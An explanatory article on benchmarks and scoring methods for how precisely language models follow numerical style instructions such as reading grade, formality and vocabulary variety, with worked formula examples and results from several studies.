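# Measuring whether language models follow fine-grained instructions about style

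## What does it mean to follow a fine-grained instruction about style?

A fine-grained instruction about style asks a language model for a particular amount of some property of a text, such as a seventh-grade reading level, 15 words per sentence, or humour at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A coarse instruction names only the property, as in "be formal" or "make it funny". A tester can check a coarse instruction by deciding whether the text is formal, but needs to measure how formal it is to check a fine-grained one. An *attribute* is any property that a text can have to a greater or lesser degree. A *target value* is the amount of an attribute that the instruction asks for, and a *measure* is a procedure that assigns a text a value for one attribute.

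Researchers also use "fine-grained" in other senses. *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control* (Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) uses it for small linguistic features, such as the number of adverbs in a text, and classes formality and sentiment as coarse. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the finest level is a concrete marker. For example, if the coarse aim is enthusiasm, the fine one is to include the word "hooray". Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, scored about 3 out of 4 at both the coarse and the fine level when the instruction was in its prompt. But a single "hooray" fully satisfies the fine instruction, so this kind of test gives little evidence of whether a model can control amounts.

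### Where the task came from

People gave each other numerical instructions about style long before language models existed. The US Air Force required the narrative sections of the manuals for its C-5A aircraft to stay at or below a tenth-grade reading level, as Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues recount in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). It set this limit because technicians made more mistakes when the manuals were harder to read.

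In computing, the task grew out of two lines of research, which Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) review in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. Research on controllable text generation produced models that write with a given topic, sentiment or set of keywords, often through extra training or by using a second model to influence the choice of words. Research on text style transfer aimed to change the style of an existing text while keeping its content. Large language models then made it possible to put the request in a prompt, without any training. Zhou and colleagues defined the graded version as a separate task, in which the user also sets how strong the attribute should be.

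Fine-grained control of style is useful in education, where the same explanation has to reach readers of different ages, and in accessibility. Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *LingGen*, give the example of people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs the use of language, who need texts with controlled word frequency, sentence structure and lexical density. A single readability grade does not provide that control. Alhafni and colleagues want models to write like a particular person. They averaged the linguistic habits of each of 251 bloggers and reviewers into a profile, then used each profile as a set of target values.

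In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) study *steerability*, a model's ability to satisfy many different user goals reliably. Their concern is that a model can do well on tests of reasoning and still fail to deliver what a particular user specified. They test steerability through style because a program can measure some attributes of style exactly.

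### Why amounts are harder to test

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a writer who adjusts an email's formality to suit the recipient. The email can be too formal or too casual, and a yes-or-no test does not measure how far it is from the right level.

An instruction gets harder to follow when it sets several amounts at once. Many sentences have exactly ten words, but far fewer also have a prescribed grammatical structure, certain keywords and a certain sentiment. Elgaar and Amiri point out that with enough precise targets, only a handful of texts, or a single one, may remain. If the targets come from different sources, there may be no text that meets them all, and then any model would fail. Elgaar and Amiri avoid this by measuring an existing text and using the results as targets, so that at least one solution exists.

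Some combinations of attributes are also rare in practice. Chang and colleagues note that users often want a text "more formal and longer" but seldom "more formal but shorter". A test that draws its requests from chat logs will contain few requests for formal but shorter text, so a model that lengthens everything it makes formal could still pass. Chang and colleagues therefore spread their requests evenly over the possible combinations. They also measure the attributes that a request doesn't mention, because a model asked only to make a text harder to read may change its formality too.

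### Numbers, levels and words like "slightly"

An exact number is the strictest kind of target. It leaves little room for dispute about what it means, as long as both sides count the same way. Elgaar and Amiri specify between 1 and 40 values at once, from word counts to syntactic features.

Humour has no natural unit, so testers use levels. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses five, from 0 for none of the attribute to 4 for as much as possible; Zhou and colleagues use ten. Nobody can prove that a single text's humour is at level 3, but a level 3 text should be funnier than a level 2 text written for the same prompt, and testers can check that.

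Everyday requests probably use words of degree rather than numbers or levels. Chang and colleagues place each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and express the size of the requested change in words. Their prompts use "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between, so "make this more formal" covers everything from 0.2 to 0.5. The model isn't given these cut-offs. To avoid penalizing it for vague prompts, Chang and colleagues sort the requested and delivered values into the same bands before comparing them, but they still expect the vagueness to cause some error.

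*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) cites a 1959 survey in which Cliff showed that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of the intensity people perceive in an adjective. So people share some sense of "slightly", though nothing ties it to 0.2 on a researcher's scale.

### Writing and rewriting

Tests use one of two kinds of task. In a writing task, the model produces a new text. Labroo and colleagues ask for an argument on a given claim, the continuation of a story, or a description of structured data, with 75 items of each kind. There is no earlier version of the text, so the tester compares the result with the target value, or with other texts the model wrote for the same item at other levels.

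In a rewriting task, the model receives a text and has to change it. In their main test, Chang and colleagues pair each of 64 source texts from news, social media, novels and screen synopses with 32 different requests, for a total of 2,048. The tester can compare the new text with the original to see how far each attribute moved and in which direction. Unlike in a writing task, the new text must also remain a version of the original. Otherwise, a model could answer "make this harder to read" with an unrelated difficult text. Chang and colleagues had a language model flag such cases and then reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

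### Three kinds of measure

A *rule-based measure* is a fixed program, such as a word count or a readability formula. It always gives the same text the same value, and anyone can inspect the calculation. Chang and colleagues chose rule-based measures because, with a less transparent measure, an apparent failure of the model might really be an error in the measure. This choice limits which attributes can be measured, since some, such as humour, have no accepted formula.

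A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign values to new texts. Elgaar and Amiri trained one to imitate their 40 rule-based measures, though strictly it predicts numbers, not classes. They needed it because several of the control methods they compared work by tracing an error back through the measure, which is impossible with an ordinary counting program. Its estimated errors correlated at 0.8 with the true ones. That was accurate enough to guide those methods, but Elgaar and Amiri used the exact programs for the final scores.

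A *judge* is a language model that rates or compares texts on an attribute. It needs no formula or special training, so it can assess attributes such as humour, politeness or persuasiveness. But judges have biases. When Labroo and colleagues asked one to rank five texts in a single pass, it put the first text at the bottom disproportionately often. They switched to having it compare two texts at a time, and showed each pair in both orders.

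Model judges and formulas do not always agree, even on attributes that both can measure. Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, compare source texts with their rewrites, and checked its judgments against the formulas. The judge agreed with the formula in 84% of cases on length, 73% on formality, 73% on reading difficulty and 67% on variety of vocabulary, where chance would give 50%. The disagreement on length is odd, since a word count can hardly be wrong about which text is longer. The wording may partly explain this, because the judge had to say which version was "more verbose", and a long text need not be verbose.

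### Three formulas on one passage

Three rule-based measures come up again and again in this field. The following invented passage is short enough to work them out by hand:

> The museum opened a new gallery in April. It holds old maps of the river, and visitors often sketch them.

It has 2 sentences, 20 words and 30 syllables.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school grade that a reader needs in order to understand a text. Kincaid and colleagues derived it from tests on 531 Navy personnel, who filled in missing words in 18 passages from training manuals. A passage received a given grade if half of the readers at that grade could restore at least 35% of the gaps. A statistical fit then gave the formula that best predicted these grades from two averages:

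$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \cdot \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

For the museum passage this gives 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 6.01, or sixth grade. One more word per sentence adds about 0.4 of a grade, and one more syllable in every ten words adds about 1.2. The formula measures only sentence length and word length, so "museum" raises the grade more than an obscure one-syllable word would, even though most children know "museum". Kincaid and colleagues considered readability formulas accurate only to within one grade, so a tester who treats 7.4 as a failure to reach grade 7 is asking for more precision than the formula has as a measure of difficulty.

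The formality score comes from Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*. Their fuller account, *Formality of Language* (1999), starts from the idea that formal language avoids ambiguity by depending as little as possible on context. "I'll see him tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom, and on what day; a formal version would supply both names and the date. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles tend to carry such explicit information. Pronouns, adverbs and interjections tend to lean on the context, and so do verbs, because their tense refers to the moment of speaking. The score subtracts one group from the other, with each word class as a percentage of all words:

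$$F = \frac{(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles}) - (\text{pronouns} + \text{verbs} + \text{adverbs} + \text{interjections}) + 100}{2}$$

The museum passage has 6 nouns, 2 adjectives, 2 prepositions and 3 articles, which make up 65% of its words. Its 2 pronouns, 3 verbs and 1 adverb make up another 30%, which is subtracted. The conjunction "and" belongs to neither group. The score is (65 − 30 + 100) / 2 = 67.5.

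That score is surprisingly high for two plain sentences about a museum. In Heylighen and Dewaele's Dutch material, everyday speech scored around 40, novels 52.5 and newspapers 68.1. The middle 95% of Chang and colleagues' English source texts scored between 40.4 and 69.1, which would put the museum sentences near the top. One problem is that the sample is too short. The score's inventors warned in 2002 that a sample needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable, and the warning also appears in the documentation of *formality*, a software function that computes the score. The other problem is that the score depends only on each word's part of speech, so "kids" and "children" count the same, as do a slang noun and a legal term.

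The type-token ratio measures variety of vocabulary. It divides the number of different words (types) by the number of all words (tokens):

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{different words}}{\text{all words}}$$

In the museum passage, only "the" occurs twice, so the ratio is 19 / 20 = 0.95. The ratio measures repetition, not whether the words are rare, precise or suitable. It also falls as a text gets longer, because long texts have to reuse words like "the" and "of", so it is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths.

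Chang and colleagues therefore use a refinement, the measure of textual lexical diversity. A program goes through the text word by word, updating the type-token ratio. When the ratio drops below a threshold (usually 0.72), the program ends that stretch of text and restarts the ratio for the next one. The measure is the average length of the stretches, so a higher number means a more varied vocabulary. In the museum passage, the ratio never drops below the threshold, so no stretch is completed. Chang and colleagues left out source texts of fewer than 50 words because the measure is not valid for them.

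None of these formulas measures meaning. Shuffling the words within each sentence of the museum passage would leave the grade at 6.0, the formality at 67.5 and the type-token ratio at 0.95, as long as every word kept its word class.

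## How is the gap between requested and delivered style turned into a score?

A measure gives each text a value, such as a reading grade of 8.2. To judge a model, a tester compares hundreds or thousands of these values with their targets and summarizes the results in a single number, a *score*. A tester can calculate this score in several ways, and the same texts can do well on one score and badly on another.

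### Counting hits

The simplest score is the *success rate*, the percentage of a model's texts that meet the request. Few texts match a target value exactly, so testers can divide the scale into bands and count a text as a success if it falls in the requested band. Alhafni and colleagues set the bands by sorting their training texts on each attribute and dividing them into ten groups of equal size.

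This percentage depends on the number of bands. Picking one of ten bands at random succeeds 10% of the time, and picking one of four succeeds 25% of the time. Alhafni and colleagues therefore also calculate how much better the model does than a random pick:

$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{\text{success rate} - \text{random success rate}}{\text{random success rate}}$$

A success rate of 30% is a 200% improvement over chance if there are ten bands, but only a 20% improvement if there are four. On the test by Alhafni and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, had an average success rate of 22% but still did poorly on relative improvement. One possible reason is that the number of bands varies between attributes. A few attributes with few bands can raise the average success rate, but they hardly affect the median improvement, which Alhafni and colleagues report.

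Counting how many texts land in the requested band treats all misses alike. If the band for seventh grade runs from 6.5 to 7.5, texts at 7.6 and 12 both count as misses. Bands that hold equal numbers of texts are also narrow where texts are common and wide at the extremes, so the same error can be a miss in the middle of the scale and a hit near its end.

### Averaging the misses

To take the size of each miss into account, a tester can average the distances between the measured values and the target values. If $z_i^*$ is the target value for text $i$ and $\hat z_i$ is the measured value, the *mean absolute error* and the *mean squared error* over $n$ texts are

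$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat z_i - z_i^*\right| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat z_i - z_i^*\right)^2$$

Mean squared error suits a tester who minds one large miss more than several small ones. Suppose a model writes four texts, and each one misses its target sentence length by 2 words. The mean absolute error is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. If three texts are perfect and the fourth is off by 8 words, the mean absolute error is still 2, but the mean squared error rises to 16.

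Errors in raw units are easy to interpret but hard to combine. Elgaar and Amiri's model missed its targets by an average of 0.17 for the number of T-units (main clauses with everything that depends on them) and 12.00 for a vocabulary score based on the age at which people learn words. The average of these two errors would depend almost entirely on the vocabulary score. Elgaar and Amiri therefore express each attribute in standard deviations, calculated from their training texts, before they compute the mean squared error. On this scale, a model that receives no targets should score about 2.

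A standard deviation depends on the collection of texts it comes from. If sentence length has a standard deviation of 10 words in a mixed collection and 3 words in a collection of news reports, a miss of 5 words adds 0.25 to the sum of squares when scaled by the first and 2.8 when scaled by the second. Such errors are comparable across studies only if the standard deviations come from the same texts.

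The score also depends on whether averaging happens before or after the gap is measured. Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4 repeatedly pick the more intense of two texts, then turn the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A text rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of winning the comparison. They give each of their ten levels an expected rating, spaced evenly between a minimum and a maximum. For each level, they average the ratings of all the texts before measuring the distance to the expected rating.

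Averaging the ratings can hide large misses. On Zhou and colleagues' anger scale, "I'm neither for nor against the idea" belongs to a group with an average rating of 1,011, and "I've had enough of this nonsense!" to one with an average of 1,994. If a user asked twice for a level with an expected rating of 1,500 and got these two answers, the average would be almost exactly right, though both answers are badly wrong. To catch such misses, Zhou and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the ratings at each level, averaged over the levels. This doesn't measure whether the ratings are close to the requested level, since a model that ignored the level and always wrote equally angry texts would have a standard deviation of zero.

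A mean squared error covers both problems, because for texts with the same target value

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average value} - \text{target value})^2 + \text{variance of the values}$$

Reporting the two terms separately is still useful because they need different fixes. A user can correct a model that is always 200 points too angry by asking for less anger, but this doesn't work if the model's errors are unpredictable.

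### Comparing orders

A tester can average how far texts miss their targets only if the targets and texts can be placed on the same scale. For a trait like humour, where the tester has only requested levels and a judge, the score can instead be based on how the judge ranks the texts.

Labroo and colleagues take the five texts that a model wrote for one item, at levels 0 to 4, and have the judge compare every pair. A win counts 1 and a tie 0.5, averaged over the two orders in which the judge sees the pair. If the judge simply prefers whichever text comes first, its two verdicts cancel out and the pair counts as a tie. Adding up each text's points gives a ranking, which Labroo and colleagues compare with the requested order by Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties in the ranking, the formula is

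$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a text's requested and delivered rank and $n$ is the number of texts. The result is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one, and random orders average 0. For five texts, the denominator is 120. If two neighbours swap places, each is off by one rank, so the sum of squares is 2 and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the funniest text drops to the bottom and the other four each move up one place, the sum is 20 and $\rho$ falls to 0, even though four of the five texts are still in the right order among themselves.

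Labroo and colleagues average $\rho$ over all the items in a task. They also calculate a version with the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near its ends, so the step from 0.8 to 0.9 counts almost four times as much as the step from 0 to 0.1. The transformation turns the $\rho$ of 1 for a perfect order into infinity, so that value needs a cap before averaging.

Rank correlation leaves out the amounts. Suppose that a user asks two models for the same text at grades 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12:

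| | Delivered grades | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 | 1.0 | 2.28 grades |
| Model B | 4, 6, 10, 8, 12 | 0.9 | 0.80 grades |

Model A gets a perfect score even though its five texts are nearly identical, while Model B covers the whole range and loses a tenth of a point for one swap. If a formula grades each text, a tester can check the grades and see that Model A's texts barely differ. If a judge only picks the funnier of two texts, the results are the same for five barely amusing texts in the right order as for five that range from solemn to hilarious.

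In practice, too, models can get the order of texts right and still miss the requested amounts. In *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?* (2023), language models rewrote texts to eight target values between 5 and 95 on the Flesch reading ease scale, where higher numbers mean easier texts. The models put the eight versions in a sensible order, but their typical error was as wide as two of the scale's readability ranges, and fewer than 25% of the texts landed in the right range. The study attributes this to the models' lack of an exact understanding of the formula, which they would need to hit a number but not to make one version easier than another.

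The same study checks whether the output's readability depends on the source text. If a model hits its targets, easy and difficult sources should end up equally readable, so the correlation between source and output readability should be 0. A model that only makes each text somewhat easier or harder could order the eight versions of every text perfectly and still fail this check, because its outputs from easy sources would remain easier than those from difficult ones.

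### Steering error and its two parts

The scores described so far each measure one attribute. Chang and colleagues represent each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. A single distance between the requested and delivered styles then covers all the attributes, including those the request did not mention.

The axes need comparable units. Chang and colleagues use 0-to-1 scales whose ends span the middle 95% of their source texts, which is grade 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty and 78 to 1,509 words for length. A distance of 0.1 therefore means about one school grade or 143 words. It is debatable whether these matter equally to a reader, but any distance that combines grades and words has to treat some number of words as equal to a grade. Values beyond the ends count as 0 or 1, so lengthening a text from 1,600 to 3,000 words doesn't change the score.

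Let $z_0$ be the position of the source text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the position of the model's output. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between target and output:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (z_i^* - \hat z_i)^2}$$

If a request leaves an attribute out, its target value is the value it had in the source.

This distance does not reveal whether the model made too small a change or changed the wrong thing. To find out, compare the requested change $r = z^* - z_0$ with the delivered change $d = \hat z - z_0$. The delivered change has a part that runs along the requested direction, with length $a = d \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$ (negative if the text moved the wrong way), and a part at right angles to it, $d_\perp$. The request itself has no part at right angles, so everything in $d_\perp$ is error. Along the requested direction,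 the error is the difference between $\lVert r \rVert$ and $a$. Since the two errors meet at a right angle, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert^2 = (\lVert r \rVert - a)^2 + \lVert d_\perp \rVert^2$$

Chang and colleagues turn each part into a proportion:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\bigl|\,\lVert r \rVert - a\,\bigr|}{\lVert r \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

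*Miscalibration* is the amount by which the text fell short of the requested change or overshot it, divided by the size of that request. A score of 0.25 means the text missed by a quarter of the requested change. *Orthogonality* is the size of the side effects, the changes nobody asked for, divided by the size of the delivered change. This equals the sine of the angle between the requested and delivered changes. For both scores, 0 is best.

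Take reading difficulty as the first axis and formality as the second. A source text at (0.3, 0.3) has a reading grade of about 5.8 and a formality score of 49. The user asks for a harder text, with a target of (0.7, 0.3), or grade 9.9 at the same formality. The model's output is at (0.6, 0.5), which is grade 8.9 with a formality score of 55. The requested change is (0.4, 0) and the delivered change is (0.3, 0.2), so

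- the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.224$
- the miscalibration is $0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25$
- the orthogonality is $0.2 / \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.55$

Other outputs for the same request would get these values:

| Output | What happened | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | most of the change, plus a side effect | 0.224 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| (0.7, 0.5) | the full change, plus the same side effect | 0.200 | 0 | 0.45 |
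| (0.3, 0.3) | an unchanged copy of the source | 0.400 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.31) | almost a copy, slightly more formal | 0.400 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | an easier text instead of a harder one | 0.600 | 1.5 | 0 |

For the copy, orthogonality is strictly 0 divided by 0, but Chang and colleagues treat copying as a trivial way to minimize it. In the next row, a change of 0.01 in formality, too small for any reader to notice, moves orthogonality from its best possible value to its worst, while the steering error stays the same to three decimal places. A text that moves in exactly the wrong direction also has an orthogonality of 0. Orthogonality is therefore only informative alongside miscalibration, which reveals both the copy and the move in the wrong direction.

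If a model returns the original text unchanged, its steering error equals the size of the requested change. Such a model could therefore get a low average error on a test full of small requests.

Chang and colleagues give the example of a news story about a television talent show, with the instruction to make it much more informal. Llama-3.1-8B returned the story unchanged, for a steering error of 0.564. A further-trained version of the model produced a chatty rewrite with an error of 0.267. The rewrite was almost exactly as informal as requested, but its reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because its sentences were so long. From these figures, the rewrite's orthogonality works out at about 0.43, against 0 for the unchanged copy, so a comparison based only on side effects would favor the copy even though it ignored the instruction.

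Steering error doesn't show how a miss is spread across attributes. With four attributes, an error of 0.4 in only one gives the same distance as an error of 0.2 in each. The maximum distance also grows with the number of attributes, from 1.41 for two to 2 for four, so a tester can't compare results from spaces where that number differs. Miscalibration and orthogonality have different denominators, so their reported values don't add up to the steering error. Chang and colleagues point out that both can improve while the median steering error stays the same.

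Chang and colleagues sort the values into bands before scoring to allow for vague words like "slightly", but this also makes the score coarser. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, the public page for their test, lists median steering errors for 17 models and settings from GPT-3.5 to Qwen3. The list contains only six different values, $\sqrt{9}/7$, $\sqrt{10}/7$ and so on up to $\sqrt{14}/7$, as one would expect if the error on each attribute could only be a whole number of sevenths. Four Llama models share the value 0.452. Two models that tie on this list are therefore not necessarily equally good, and a difference of about 0.02 is only one step between listed values.

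### Which targets go into the test

A score is an average over requests, so it depends on which requests the tester includes. Suppose a model has a steering error of 0.4 when asked to make texts more formal and longer, and 0.6 when asked to make them more formal and shorter. If nine in ten requests are of the first kind, as they might be in chat logs, the average error is 0.42. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the average is 0.50.

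Both figures are valid. The average of 0.42 estimates how well the model serves its present users. The average of 0.50 better indicates whether the model can control length and formality separately, and it gives weight to users with unusual needs, but no real group of users makes requests in the proportions it is based on.

Chang and colleagues chose even coverage. They start with 8,303 texts, which crowd together in some parts of the space, and train a simple classifier to distinguish the positions of these texts from random points spread evenly over the space. If the classifier gives a text's position a probability $P$ of belonging to a real text, that text gets the weight $(1-P)/P$ when they draw the sources for the test. A text in a crowded region with $P = 0.8$ has a weight of 0.25, and one in a sparse region with $P = 0.2$ has a weight of 4. To create each request, they pick three of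 the four attributes at random and move each up or down by between 0.1 and 0.7.

Requests must stay within the scale, so a text that scores 0.8 on an attribute can move up by at most 0.2 but down by as much as 0.7. Since Chang and colleagues draw evenly from the permitted range, about 86% of the requests to change that attribute would ask for less of it. Texts near the extremes mostly receive requests to move towards the middle, which gives an advantage to a model that makes every text more average.

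When Chang and colleagues repeated the test without weighting the source texts, the results were similar but slightly worse. This suggests the choice of sources mattered little here. The comparison doesn't show whether the choice of requests matters, because they spread the requests widely in both versions.

Even if each requested value is within the scale for its axis, there may be no text that has all of those values together. Chang and colleagues assume that such a text exists. The profiles of Alhafni and colleagues may have the same problem, because each is an average over everything a person has written, and that average may not match any text the person wrote or could write.

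Even a target that some writer could reach may lie beyond a particular model. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this problem from poor control. They compare three texts by how well each would satisfy the user: the best possible text, the best text the model can produce, and the text the user actually gets. The total shortfall then splits into two gaps:

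$$\underbrace{\text{best possible} - \text{best the model can produce}}_{\text{producibility gap}} \; + \; \underbrace{\text{best the model can produce} - \text{what the user gets}}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

They measure the steerability gap alone by using the model's own outputs as targets. In one test, five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. The researchers then showed 62 people the original and rewritten headlines, 118 pairs in all, and gave them five attempts to make the same model produce the rewritten version. Other people rated the results and were "very satisfied" with only 17% of them. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, as expected by chance.

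The model had already produced each target headline, so a lack of writing ability can't explain these failures. The participants' prompts might, because participants had to describe a style in words and couldn't use any that appeared only in the target headline. The result therefore describes people and models together, whereas Chang and colleagues fill in a fixed prompt, so their result doesn't depend on the user's skill. A small steerability gap also doesn't prove that a model is good. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model that could only ever produce one text would have no steerability gap.

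### The scores side by side

| Score | A good value means that | It can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | many texts land in the requested band | how far off the misses are, and how many hits luck would give |
| Improvement over a random band | texts land in the requested band more often than random picks would | how far off the misses are |
| Mean absolute error | the misses are small on average | a few very large misses among many small ones |
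| Mean squared error | the misses are small and large ones are rare | whether one huge miss or many moderate ones caused a bad value |
| Error of the average at each level | the texts for each level average out at the right amount | wide scatter around that average |
| Spread at each level | texts for the same level have similar amounts | whether the amount is right |
| Rank correlation | a higher requested level yields more of the attribute | how much more, and whether any text has the right amount |
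| Steering error | all attributes end up near their target values | which attribute is off, and whether the cause is a side effect |
| Miscalibration | the text moved about as far as requested in the requested direction | side effects, and whether the text went too far or not far enough |
| Orthogonality | little of the text's movement went into side effects | copying, moves in the wrong direction, and the size of the movement |

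## How close do models come to targets that a program can compute?

Researchers have used rule-based measures to set targets and check the results, for single attributes such as length or reading grade and for profiles of dozens of attributes. Prompted models usually change their writing in the requested direction, but often by far too much or too little. The prompted models tested all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the size of these errors may differ in models from late 2026.

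### Profiles of real writers

In an early test, Alhafni and colleagues built profiles of 251 bloggers and reviewers from 106,148 texts. Their programs measured 52 attributes in each text: the reading grade, the number of sentences, the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks), 14 parts of speech, 32 grammatical relations such as subject and object, and three relations between clauses, such as contrast. They divided each attribute's values into bands, with as few as 3 bands for rare features and 10 for common ones, and a profile lists the person's band for each attribute. A model received a person's profile and the first sentence of a text, and had to write the rest.

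GPT-3.5's success rate of 22% on this test may understate its ability. The prompt included the profile but always asked for about 1,024 tokens, while the writers' texts averaged 241. Most of the attributes are plain counts, so a text four times too long will also have about four times too many verbs and commas. It's unclear how much this lowered the score, since the one GPT-3.5 output that Alhafni and colleagues print is only about 90 words long.

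The best results came from a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a small open model. Alhafni and colleagues trained it on other texts by the same 251 people, with the writer's profile placed before each text. Its output fell in the right band for length 33.0% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a version trained on the same texts without profiles. For reading grade, the rates were 46.5% and 34.9%. Even a perfect imitator would probably score well below 100%, since many of a person's own texts would not match a profile that averages them all.

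In *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Chen and Zhou (2024) gave models numerical targets for up to five of 14 attributes at a time, such as 6 words and 1 noun. To set the targets, they measured a reference answer to each question, shifted its values slightly at random and discarded impossible combinations, such as more unique words than total words. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the targets by more than Llama 2-7B, a small open model trained to answer questions but not to follow such targets. A Llama model trained with the targets came closer than both.

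Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did badly because it wrote long answers whatever the target, and that the Llama models had an advantage because they had trained on answers of the same kind as the reference answers. If the second explanation is right, the test partly measures something other than control. The targets were so close to the reference answers that a model could come near them by writing a typical answer and ignoring the numbers.

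### From one target to forty

Elgaar and Amiri's 2026 comparison covers more attributes but uses older models. Their model, LingGen, builds on OPT-350M, a small open model from 2022. An added network turns the target values into a vector and adds it to the marker that opens the text, where it can influence every later word. During training, a program hides a random share of the 40 targets so that the model learns to work with any subset.

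Elgaar and Amiri compared LingGen with Llama 3.1-70B, a far larger open model from 2024. Llama had no training for the task. Its prompt defined the attributes and listed the target values. Both models wrote 6,000 texts of at most 100 tokens for each number of targets. These are the mean squared errors, with every attribute in standard deviations:

| Targets at once | OPT-350M, no targets | Llama 3.1-70B, prompted | Alhafni and colleagues' method | LingGen |
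|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 4.22 | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 3.22 | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 2.29 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 2.03 | 3.11 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average | 2.00 | 3.11 | 1.71 | 1.08 |

Taking square roots of the errors gives a typical miss of about 1.0 standard deviation for LingGen and about 1.8 for Llama, which did worse than the small model that received no targets. Elgaar and Amiri also retrained the method of Alhafni and colleagues on OPT-350M. It beat LingGen when given all 40 targets but did much worse with fewer. It was probably trained only on complete sets of targets.

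Llama did worst with a single target, which is surprising if more targets make a request harder. One possible reason is that many of the 40 attributes are totals that grow with the length of the text. If a prompt gives only one such total, the model has to infer how long the text should be, whereas a prompt with 20 targets probably includes the word count or something close to it.

The errors on individual attributes are easier to interpret. These are average absolute errors:

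| Attribute | OPT-350M, no targets | Llama 3.1-70B, prompted | LingGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.08 | 10.43 | 1.76 |
| Content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | 6.89 | 6.04 | 1.50 |
| "Sophisticated" (less common) words | 3.56 | 4.30 | 1.28 |
| Share of words that are different | 11 points | 8 points | 6 points |

On three of these four attributes, Llama came closer than the model without targets, so the numbers in the prompt had some effect. Llama's poor mean squared error probably reflects very large misses on some texts and attributes. In one example from Elgaar and Amiri, the target was 11 sophisticated words and Llama produced 30. A word counts as sophisticated if it is infrequent in a particular collection of American English. A prompted model can apply that definition roughly, but it has no frequency list to consult, whereas LingGen was trained on millions of measured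 examples.

Llama also had larger errors on structure. It missed the number of T-units, or main clauses, by an average of 0.57, compared with 0.17 for LingGen, and the number of complex noun phrases by 2.36, compared with 0.84. But LingGen had trouble with structure too. When asked for two sentences with three dependent clauses in total, both models wrote two sentences with no dependent clauses.

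Other examples show that a response can meet its targets without making sense. Asked for no sophisticated words and no repetition, Llama wrote "cat the dog", which meets both targets. Even a word count can apparently be wrong. Elgaar and Amiri list the five-word sentence "They are very happy now" as four words and mark it as a failure to write five.

The comparison favors LingGen, which learned from 6.8 million texts that the same programs had measured, while Llama got one prompt and no examples. The targets also come from texts that Elgaar and Amiri cut off after 100 tokens, presumably mid-sentence in some cases, and a chat model rarely ends its output mid-sentence. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn these attributes, but weaker evidence about the best that a prompted model could do.

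### A sixth-grade answer

Reading level is a more familiar target, and it matters in medicine. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put 533 health questions to 25 models, such as how to quit smoking or why people call high blood pressure a "silent killer". They told the models to answer at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 and use no medical terms.

The figures that Qiu and colleagues report show more undershooting than overshooting, at least among commercial models, although the researchers write that the models often overshot the target. Ten of the 12 commercial models averaged below grade 6 on all four types of question (advice, facts, definitions and reasons). OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest averages, between 3.1 and 4.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overshot, with averages between 7.7 and 9.4.

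Kincaid and colleagues gave their formula a one-grade margin of error. Only four of the 25 models had averages within that margin on every type of question: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and InternLM3-8B. Three of these are fairly small open models. Llama 3.1-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, was further off, at 7.8 to 8.8.

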